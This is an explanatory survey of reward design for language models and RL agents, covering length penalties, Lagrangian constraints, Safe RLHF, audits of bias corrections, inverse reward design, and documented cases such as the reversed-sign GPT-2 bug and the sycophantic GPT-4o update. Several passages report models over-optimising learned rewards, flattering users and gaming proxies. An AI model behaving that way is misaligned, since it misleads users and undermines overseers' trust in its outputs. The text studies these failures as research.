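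Neither chat benchmark was designed to detect overconfidence or reduced accuracy on factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues found both problems using the same reward model with a subtracted length penalty. GR3's discount may be too gentle to cause them, but testing that would require asking the model factual questions and having it state its confidence. Li and colleagues advise developers to watch for overly short answers in safety-critical uses.

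### Penalising only right or only wrong answers

When a program can mark each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), GR3 is equivalent to a length penalty on right answers alone. Wrong answers stay at 0 and right ones always score more than 0, so the length term can reorder the right answers but can't rank a wrong answer above a right one.

On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GR3 solved 46.9% of problems using 8,582 tokens on average, compared with 44.7% and 12,540 tokens for ordinary GRPO. On two programming benchmarks, the GR3 model scored slightly lower than the GRPO model but used far fewer tokens.

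A penalty on right answers can still reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues tested Arora and Zanette's method, which subtracts up to λ points from a right answer depending on how its length compares with the group's. With λ = 0.2, accuracy on a set of fairly easy mathematics problems was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. In one wrong answer, the model reduced the rotation of a complex number to a single garbled line.

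That outcome isn't optimal under the objective. A right answer scores at least 0.8 points however long it is, so a policy that is right 87.2% of the time averages at least 0.70, while one that is right 60.5% of the time averages at most 0.605. Training seems to have pushed the policy past the optimum. Li and colleagues attribute this to the method measuring length relative to the spread of lengths in the group. On easy questions the answers are nearly all the same length, so a few extra tokens lead to a large penalty. GR3 compares each length with the average instead.

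Restricting a penalty to correct answers is harder when a reward model gives a continuous score, because the designer has to choose a threshold. Suppose answers scoring above 0.8 lose 0.1 for length. An answer scoring 0.81 then drops to 0.71, below one scoring 0.79. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds, and all produced lower rewards than ordinary GRPO. Answers also became shorter than the starting model's.

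Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, had the opposite problem. When they trained models to answer questions about images, the answers became shorter, which often made them less correct. Their penalty applies only to wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest right answer in the group. If the right answers have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong answer of 80 tokens is penalised for the 40-token shortfall, up to a cap, while a wrong answer of 150 tokens is not penalised.

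This term never lowers the score of a right answer, so a right answer is still the best response wherever one is available. The penalty kept answers from shrinking during training. But adding 40 tokens of padding to a wrong answer can avoid the penalty, and a group with no right answers provides no length to compare with. Gulhane and Indurthi report an average improvement of 9.5% across their benchmarks for a 3-billion-parameter model, but that figure combines the effects of the length penalty and other rewards. For open-ended questions, an answer counts as right if its score from a learned model, or its similarity to a reference answer, is above a threshold. An error in either measure can exempt a bad short answer from the penalty or impose it on a good one.

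## Should a requirement be a constraint instead of a penalty?

Designers often add a penalty when the system must meet a fixed limit, such as 800 words or a maximum share of harmful answers. In a 2025 position paper, Ramirez and colleagues argue that this is usually a mistake. They recommend penalties for preferences, where the designer would accept a little less of one thing for more of another, and constraints for non-negotiable requirements.

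They give three reasons to prefer a constraint. First, some problems have no coefficient that produces the required answer, as in the cosine example. Second, where a working coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs, because the coefficient sets the exchange rate between the two terms, not the level the designer wants. Third, a constraint makes designers more accountable. Raising a limit on unsafe answers from 0 to 2% is a visible change that somebody has to defend, while lowering a penalty coefficient can have the same effect but look like routine tuning. For example, a team could shrink the penalty on a classifier's unfairness to gain accuracy, then report the accuracy without saying how much unfairness remains.

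### How a multiplier enforces a limit

Some limits need no special training. A program can simply stop a chatbot at 800 words, although the answer may then lack its conclusion. Ramirez and colleagues recommend enforcing a requirement directly where the problem allows it, and otherwise suggest starting with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty coefficient during training. For a loss f(x) and a requirement that g(x) be at most ε, the Lagrangian is

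$$L(x, \lambda) = f(x) + \lambda\,\big(g(x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where λ, the multiplier, can't go below zero. Training looks for the x that makes L low against the λ that makes L high. If x breaks the rule, the bracket is positive and a growing λ can raise L without limit. If x meets the rule, the best choice of λ leaves L equal to f(x). The x that does best against every λ is therefore the one with the lowest loss among those that meet the rule.

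In practice, training alternates two small updates:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta_\lambda\,(g(x_t) - \varepsilon)\big)$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta_x\,\big(\nabla f(x_t) + \lambda_{t+1}\nabla g(x_t)\big)$$

The step sizes η set how far each update moves. The multiplier λ rises while x violates the constraint and falls when there is slack. The second update is an ordinary training step on a penalised loss with coefficient λ, so a fixed penalty is the special case where η_λ is zero.

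In the earlier example, x is the length in hundreds of words, the learned loss is (x − 10)², and the limit is x ≤ 8. The algorithm starts at x = 10 and λ = 0, with η_λ = 1 and η_x = 0.25.

1. The length is 2 over the limit, so λ rises from 0 to 2. The slope of L is 2(10 − 10) + 2 = 2, and x falls by 0.25 × 2 to 9.5.
2. The length is still 1.5 over, so λ rises to 3.5. The slope is 2(9.5 − 10) + 3.5 = 2.5, and x falls to 8.875.

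By the fourth round, x is just under 8 and λ has reached 4.72, which is too high. x then dips to about 7.78 while λ falls, and they settle at x = 8 and λ = 4. If retraining the reward model doubled its losses, λ would settle at 8 and the length would still be 800 words. With the fixed coefficient of 1/3 in the earlier version of this example, the length drifted to about 890 words.

### Why the cosine example needs damping

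Plain updates of this kind fail in the cosine example with a limit of 0.5. Even with the right multiplier, about 0.58, the correct answer of π/6 (about 0.52) is a maximum of L over x, not a minimum. If x drifts up to 0.6, the slope of L is −sin(0.6) + 0.58 cos(0.6), or about −0.09, so the next step takes x further over the limit. The multiplier then rises, but it lags because it accumulates past violations. By the time it has pushed x back, it is too large, and x overshoots the answer on the other side. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on the limit, x either circled the answer or stopped at one end of the range. At π/2 the slope of sin(x) is zero, so no multiplier can move x away.

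The remedy is to make the multiplier depend on the current violation as well as the accumulated ones. Engineers call this a PI controller, for "proportional" and "integral". Ramirez and colleagues in effect added 12 times the current violation to the multiplier. At x = 0.6 the violation is 0.065, which raises the multiplier from 0.58 to about 1.35. The slope becomes +0.55, and the next step moves x back towards π/6. With this damping, training reached the right answer at every limit they tried. A much smaller factor would also work. For a limit of 0.5, any factor above about 1.5 makes π/6 stable if the steps are small.

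A fixed coefficient can also solve this problem if the penalty applies only to the excess over the limit. The usual penalty is weak because it keeps penalizing the quantity after the requirement has been met, more than because its coefficient is fixed. The sum cos(x) + c max(0, sin(x) − 0.5) is lowest at π/6 for every c above 1.73, and in the length example any coefficient above 4 on the excess gives exactly 800 words. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes one for language models. The designer still has to guess a large enough coefficient, and training can still get stuck at π/2, but a range of coefficients works and the limit appears explicitly in the formula.

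### Is a limit easier to hit?

Ramirez and colleagues' main evidence on tuning is the classification test in which none of 20 penalty coefficients hit the 70% target. They also tried the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, and 15 of them landed within a percentage point of the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest to it. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly or, when the step size was zero, didn't move.

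They concede that a finer search might find a working coefficient, and their results support this. In the successful runs the multiplier settled at 1.83, between two of the coefficients they tried, 1 and 2.15. A designer who fixed the coefficient at 1.83 would probably have got much the same classifier. The test supports the claim that penalties are harder to tune, but it isn't a second case in which they can't work.

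Their other test repeats a 2022 experiment by Gallego-Posada and others. A small network had to recognise handwritten digits with no more than 50% of its weights in use. Ramirez and colleagues penalised the share in use and searched for the coefficient by bisection on a logarithmic scale, stopping when the share was within one percentage point of 50%.

| Training run | Coefficient | Weights in use |
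|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Gallego-Posada's team had shown that the Lagrangian method can reach the target in one run, and Ramirez and colleagues found that a constrained run took only 1.6% longer than a penalised one. They also say that overshooting the target harms performance, but these figures don't show this, since training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

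The search by Ramirez and colleagues complicates the argument about accountability. They used a penalty in all seven runs but stated a target, so anyone can check the result against it and see that 50.5% strictly misses. A team that publishes its limit can be held to it whichever method it uses. Constrained training makes it harder to leave the limit unspecified, because the program won't run without one, but it doesn't make anyone publish it.

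### Language models with a stated limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of the method on chatbots. Raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so nobody had to decide whether a thorough answer to a dangerous question was "better" than a refusal. Agreement between raters was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Dai and colleagues fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the harmlessness judgements. The cost model also used yes-or-no safety labels, which set its zero point so that harmful responses should score above 0 and harmless ones below.

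Safe RLHF aims for every response to have a cost, a learned score for harmfulness, of at most 0. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so the method limits only the average cost, with an adjustable margin, and enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. After three rounds of training on a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful responses on the paper's test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and raters also found the answers more helpful.

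That fall doesn't show how much the multiplier contributed, because each round also brought new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. Their comparison of the multiplier with seven fixed coefficients from 0.01 to 100 is a better test. Low coefficients favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and high ones did the reverse. Coefficients of 1 and 2 gave a more balanced result but still did worse than the moving multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. One drawback of the method is that it requires training three models (reward, cost and policy), as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out.

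None of the seven fixed coefficients matched the multiplier, which is a little surprising because Ramirez and colleagues' first reason has much less force here. The average reward and average cost are both weighted sums of the policy's probabilities, and the KL penalty is bowl-shaped in those probabilities. The problem is therefore convex over all possible policies, and some fixed coefficient has the same optimum as the limit on average cost. Training adjusts a network's weights instead of the probabilities, so the match is only approximate. But the search was also coarse, and a coefficient between 1 and 5 might have closed some of the gap.

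Without a KL penalty, a constraint and a fixed penalty coefficient may not have the same best policy, as *ReLOAD* (2023) explains. Suppose answering earns 1 reward point and 1 penalty point, refusing earns neither, and the average number of penalty points must stay at or below 0.3. The best policy under this constraint answers 30% of the time. If the penalty points are instead subtracted from the reward with a fixed coefficient, the best policy always answers when the coefficient is below 1 and never answers when it is above 1. At exactly 1, every mix of answering and refusing scores the same.

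### Constraining the learned reward itself

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used limits to stop a policy from over-optimising its learned rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text measures in place of human judgement. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell, much like Gao and colleagues' gold scores.

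They reversed the usual roles of the terms by training the policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while raising each reward to its turning point and no further. This gave better final scores than ordinary training with fixed weights, and the scores held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the reward limits 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

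Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed penalty weights from ten runs and also needed ten runs to find the constraint limits, so using constraints did not shorten the search. A later version of the method adjusted the limits during a single run of twice the length, but every version needed some access to the true evaluation. Without a reliable measure of quality, a designer cannot tell from training where the reward stops being useful.

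*CAPO* (2026) extends the approach to agents without retraining their underlying model. A language model rewrites an agent's instructions, and a multiplier for each requirement rises or falls with the measured violations. The multipliers brought the instructions within the agents' limits, while methods with fixed penalties failed to keep the agents within those limits across the different domains.

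### Limits on averages, and limits that fail in use

Under a limit on average cost, very safe responses can offset dangerous ones. If three responses have a cost of −3 each and a fourth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.25, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) instead uses chance constraints, which limit how often a violation may occur. It also tests a version that uses a multiplier and needs less computation. That version kept utility within 0.02 of the main method on all three tasks but produced more harm on two of them.

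A policy can also meet its limit on the training prompts and break it on new ones. To guard against this, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, hold back some prompts for a final safety test. They train under a stricter limit than the real one, to leave a margin, and then use the held-back prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the real limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

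Suppose the limit is 0 and the average cost is −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. With 400 test responses, the 95% upper bound is about +0.03, so the model fails even though its average is below the limit. With 1,600 responses and the same average, the bound is about −0.01 and the model passes. A designer can choose the acceptable chance of wrongly passing a model.

The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. The classifications from Dai and colleagues' cost models differed from raters' safety labels in 4% to 15% of test cases.

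### When the measurement is biased

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) shows how a biased measurement can make a limit ineffective. Han trained a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, with two limits: it should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. A second open model estimated the probability that each response was harmful or a refusal.

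On harmless requests, the second model gave an average refusal probability of 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With an overestimate of 16 percentage points, the reported rate could fall to 10% only if the true rate were −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept climbing, which pushed the policy away from refusing and worked against the limit on harm. Ramirez and colleagues suggest that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the requirement can't be met. Here the policy already met the requirement, and the multiplier grew because the second model overestimated refusals.

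Han corrected the average using about 200 labelled responses for each question the scorer answered. These are the results on new prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits with the uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

He also had to change how GRPO combines rewards. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 without a multiplier, and 0.2 and −1.4 with a multiplier of 3. The gap is four times as large, but GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread, which makes the two cases identical. In runs with this fault, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, and the harm rate was 10.2%, higher than with no limit. The two versions in the table that have limits apply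 the multiplier after the division.

Han's results allow only a weak comparison with fixed penalties. In single runs of a related version, 9.7% of answers were harmful with a coefficient fixed at 2, and 7.1% were harmful with the corrected limits, where the multiplier ended at 2.09. The difference could come from the changing multiplier, the corrected scores or chance.

The limits didn't always hold on new material either. When Han set the harm limit at 20%, 10% and 5% in separate runs, the rates on new prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%, so the strictest limit was the only one exceeded. On a benchmark of image-based attacks that the model had never seen, the corrected method cut harmful answers from 28.9% to 12.8%, which was still above the 10% limit. Ramirez and colleagues answer this objection by pointing out, correctly, that penalised models face the same problem. But people may trust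 a published limit of 10% more than a coefficient of 0.3, and that trust is justified only if there is evidence from the setting where the model will be used.

### Swings, and limits that nobody can name

The overshoot was mild in the length example, but it can be severe in a large training run. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the problem to the multiplier lagging behind a quickly changing policy, which makes training alternate between breaking the limit and excessive caution. Moskovitz and colleagues kept their multipliers within fixed bounds for this reason. They also note that the standard theory guarantees only that the average over training converges, which is of little use to a developer who releases the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*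 (2026) proposes a method that targets the final policy. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that damping adds settings to tune, and they list robustness as the main unsolved problem for constrained training.

They also accept that some quantities have no natural limit. A phone has a fixed amount of memory, so a model that exceeds it is useless. But few people could say why a chatbot's answer should be acceptable at 800 words but not at 801. For most chatbots brevity is a preference, so under Ramirez and colleagues' own rule it should be handled with a penalty.

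Even a firm limit doesn't help if it applies to the wrong quantity. In the earlier two-answer example with β = 1, the careful, correct answer had 300 tokens and the confident, wrong one had 100. With no length term, the policy gave the wrong answer 27% of the time. If the designer then requires an average of at most 200 tokens, the multiplier settles at 0.5 points per 100 tokens. An auditor would find that the policy meets the limit, since its average is exactly 200 tokens, but it now gives the wrong answer half the time.

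## How can a designer check what an added term will do?

Most designers check a reward by training a system on it, watching what the system does, and changing the numbers until they like the result. In a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way (Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). Designers can also compare scores by hand before training, test the reward on a fixed set of examples, or measure what the trained policy does, but each of these methods misses some mistakes.

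### Tuning by trial and error

Booth and colleagues studied the practice in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when at the food and not thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The designer chooses four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

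Thirty people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They could have used the true score as the reward, since every available algorithm could learn from it, but 29 of them added something else. Of the 30 rewards they submitted, 25 had the right optimum when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

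One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. If the food is nine steps from the water, the best policy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking of the four conditions looks sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 points per step. An agent that walks to the food without getting thirsty on the way earns 0.3 on each step there and 1 on each of about nine steps of eating, then loses 1 on each step back, which averages roughly 0.1 points per step. 83% of participants judged the conditions one at a time like this, and only 30% talked about how the rewards would add up.

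Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants "overfit" their rewards, meaning that an earlier reward did better than the final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is fairly lenient, because an earlier reward had to beat the final one by only 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four per episode. With several earlier rewards and three algorithms, one of them could easily do so by luck.

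Their computer experiments are stronger evidence that a tuned reward may not carry over to new settings. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards, changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and trained again. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.07, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The experiments used only one small game and no learned objective. Still, designers who tune a penalty coefficient in small trial runs and then change the settings for the final run rely on the kind of carry-over that failed here.

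### Scoring two behaviours by hand

A designer can find some mistakes without training anything. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight "sanity checks" and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which they studied in detail. One check is to calculate the total reward for two behaviours that anyone would rank the same way, and see whether the better one scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

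A designer can easily write a reward that ranks crashing above staying parked by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while staying parked earns 0. With any crash penalty above 5 points, staying parked scores higher.

A penalty can put the outcomes in the right order and still be too small. With a penalty of 10, a crash halfway totals −5 and a completed trip totals 10, so a car that crashes on two trips out of three averages 0, the same as a parked car. That car crashes once every 10 kilometres. In this example, driving and staying parked score the same when the number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty in points, so a designer who wants a million kilometres between crashes needs a penalty of a million points.

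Knox and colleagues made the same calculation for the nine published rewards. Under all nine, driving scored higher than staying parked, even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

A very large crash penalty may teach an unskilled car not to move, the same inaction trap as before. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car's driving improves. The designer can then check the final penalty against the acceptable crash rate, regardless of the starting value.

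Several of their other checks also apply to added terms. Two terms may count the same harm twice, as when one penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs. A term may also reward or penalise a way of driving instead of a result. At least 13 of the 19 publications had such terms, for example a reward for staying near the centre of the lane, or a penalty for changing lanes that applies even when a pedestrian is close.

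They recommend looking for a loophole by taking a record of some bad behaviour, changing it just enough to remove the bad part, and comparing the scores. This is simple to do with text. In the earlier example of an answer with padding and caveats, a designer could delete each in turn, rescore the answer, and find before any training that deleting the caveats raises the score more than deleting the padding.

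### Finding cases worth checking

These comparisons can only find problems in the behaviours that somebody thought to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that proposes new driving situations for the designer to examine. In one, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, although the situation would have counted as easy by a standard measure of difficulty. With simulated designers, the method produced better rewards than choosing situations at random or choosing the hardest ones.

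*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a person's preferences among behaviours match the preferences that a reward implies. The measure can mislead the designer if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

For language models, Liu and colleagues need a way to choose which disagreements between the reward and the reference model to send to human raters. They sample several answers to a prompt and calculate

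$$\text{conflict}(y) = \left|\frac{r(y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|$$

where each μ is an average over the sampled answers and each σ is a standard deviation. If an answer's reward is 2 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 1.5 below, its conflict score is 3.5, and it goes near the front of the queue. A designer could include the penalty in r to see where the penalty creates new disagreements.

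This method can miss a bad answer that has both a high reward and a high probability under the reference model. Flattery may be an example, since reference models often flatter users already.

### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of examples, called the audit distribution. A trained policy produces different answers, which form the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues show how a correction can pass any test on the audit distribution and still fail on the policy-induced distribution.

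A designer can compare two policies, one trained on the original reward and one trained on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether the correction changes the true reward the policy earns and whether it changes any unwanted feature other than the one the designer meant to correct.

| Outcome | True reward | Other unwanted features |
|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | Rises | No change |
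| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

The length penalty that made a chat model overconfident and less accurate is classed as harmful substitution. By definition, substitution includes changes to a feature in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery but left the true reward the same would count. Designers should therefore report which way each feature moved.

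Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed audit distribution can reliably distinguish the first four outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every example. This is because the reference model partly determines the outcome but doesn't affect the audit scores.

A version of their proof with simple numbers shows why. Suppose the reference model's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is the sum of the three, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length from the learned reward. Confidence and quality are unrelated in the reference model's answers, but length may be correlated with either. With a KL coefficient of 1, the correction has these effects on the trained policy:

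| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Rewarding length also changes whatever correlates with length in the reference model's answers. For example, if its longer answers tend to be less confident, rewarding length lowers confidence, and removing the reward lets confidence rise. If longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward lowers quality.

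The learned reward, the correction, the true reward and the audit examples are the same in all four rows, so the audit scores are too. More accurate labels for the audit examples wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in every row.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that audits usually mislead. It also assumes that the audit examples stay the same when the reference model changes. If a designer instead samples many answers to each prompt from the reference model, its correlations will appear in those answers. The designer could then, in principle, use the formula for the optimal policy to predict how much more common training should make each answer. In practice, an answer that training makes common may be too rare in the reference model's output to appear in the sample.

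There is some evidence that audit scores are a poor guide to training results. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ivison and others in which the reward model that scored best on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest policy.

Measuring the two trained policies does distinguish the outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues prove this too, but it follows almost directly from their definitions, since they define each outcome by the changes the designer would measure. The measurements are difficult in practice because they require a list of unwanted features and some measure of the true reward. In their experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used factual accuracy as a substitute for the true reward, which works for trivia but not for advice or fiction.

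### Published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None gave the evidence needed to show that its correction worked. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve reported improved trained policies but didn't track a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure whether the trained policy's true reward changed. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, although a length correction is quite likely to affect it.

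This doesn't mean the 30 corrections failed. Most of these works came out before anyone had proposed this standard, and some of the corrections may well have worked.

The re-tests are more direct evidence of a problem. In one of them, Lamparth and colleagues applied a 2025 method by Huang and others to five reward models. The method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a near-complete success.

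That figure pools answers to different prompts, whereas a policy only ever chooses among answers to the same prompt. The two can differ greatly, as in this made-up example:

| Prompt | Length of answer (words) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 3 |
| A | 200 | 2 |
| B | 300 | 3.5 |
| B | 400 | 2.5 |

Across all four answers, the correlation between length and reward is zero. But for each prompt the longer answer scores one point less, so a policy trained on this reward would learn to write short answers.

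The re-test had a similar result. Among answers to the same prompt, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter ones on AlpacaEval, and three had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five models ended up favouring longer answers, and the four newer ones had a stronger length bias than before.

Lamparth and colleagues then used each corrected reward to pick the best of several sampled answers. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 percentage points for one model. Only two of these declines were larger than the likely sampling error, so the correction didn't fail everywhere. But a designer could not have predicted the failures from the pooled correlation.

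### Four recommendations

Lamparth and colleagues recommend the following to anyone who claims to have corrected a bias:

1. Test what the corrected reward produces. The designer can train a policy briefly on it, or sample many answers from a fixed reference model and keep the one that scores highest. The report should include the changes in true reward and in the other features.
2. Measure features that the correction didn't target. For language models, these should include at least length, confidence and flattery.
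3. Report the overall size of the rewards before and after the correction, since their scale affects the policy.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference models from different families, and calculate the correction from differences within each prompt.

The last point matters because adding 1 point to both rewards for prompt B in the example above would make the pooled correlation positive without affecting the policy's choice between the two answers. A correction based on that correlation would then penalise length, even though the longer answer to prompt B is already at a disadvantage.

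Lamparth and colleagues suggest applying only part of a correction that lowers the true reward. If some fraction raises the true reward, the full correction was probably too large. If no fraction does, the feature may have carried real information about quality. This test isn't conclusive, because in the overcorrection row of the earlier table no fraction helps even though length has no value of its own.

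The recommendations cover only the features the designer measures. A good result shows only what Lamparth and colleagues call "no substitution within the measured panel", so the policy may have changed in some other way. The recommendations also compare averages, which would miss a policy that became overconfident on half its answers and equally underconfident on the rest. A brief training run may also end before over-optimisation sets in.

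### A reversed sign

Some mistakes are in the code that combines the terms. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) describes a bug in training GPT-2 on human ratings with a KL penalty. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that raters would like least. According to the paper, this would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent.

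If r is the learned reward, the intended total is r − β KL. Reversing both signs would give −r + β KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from normal text. But the text stayed fluent, so the KL term must still have acted as a penalty in the total that the program maximised. The bug most likely reversed the whole total as well as the KL term inside it, so the KL term was reversed twice and kept its original sign. That leaves −r − β KL, which is highest for text that is natural but has a very low rating.

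The researchers had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production.

The researchers could have caught this bug by scoring one polite continuation and one explicit continuation with the same code that computed the final total in training. The explicit one would have scored higher. Testing the reward model on a fixed set of examples wouldn't have revealed the bug, because the reward model's scores were correct. Tracking the KL divergence might not have helped either, since the policy was still staying close to normal text.

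### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The next month, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said the update had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings probably added to the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

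The new signal came from users' ratings, so OpenAI was combining two learned objectives rather than adding a hand-written penalty. The same difficulty arises with a penalty, because a new term can change how much influence an existing one has. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of the ratings than an experiment that changed only one term would be.

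OpenAI had tested the trained model as well as its reward. The standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. But none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured flattery. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on what users liked, so a model that had learned to please users at the expense of honesty could do well on both.

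Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of favourable test results, and later called this the wrong decision. The company said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials looked good.

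## Can the system treat a written reward as evidence of what was meant?

Designers check a reward in the situations they think of, but the trained system also maximises it in situations they didn't consider. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the system should treat the written reward as evidence of the intended objective instead of as its definition. The designer wrote the reward with certain training situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they wanted in those situations but little evidence of what they wanted in others.

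"Inverse Reward Design" compares interpreting a written reward to interpreting ordinary conversation. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Inverse reward design likewise infers what the designer probably wanted from the reward the designer wrote.

### From the written reward to the intended one

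The method describes behaviour by a list of features φ, such as the number of squares of grass a robot crosses, and a reward by a list of weights w, the points for each feature. The score is the weighted sum wᵀφ. Suppose the designer writes the weights w̃, and a robot that optimises them in the training environment produces the features φ̃ on average. If the designer's intended weights are w, the chance of writing w̃ is

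$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w)=\sum_{w'}\exp(\beta\, w^\top \phi_{w'})$$

The exponent is the intended score of the robot's training behaviour, multiplied by β, which represents the designer's competence. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and at a high β they nearly always write one that produces the best behaviour. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward w′ the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to one.

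Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended objective after seeing the written reward:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(w)\, P(\tilde w \mid w)$$

where P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand.

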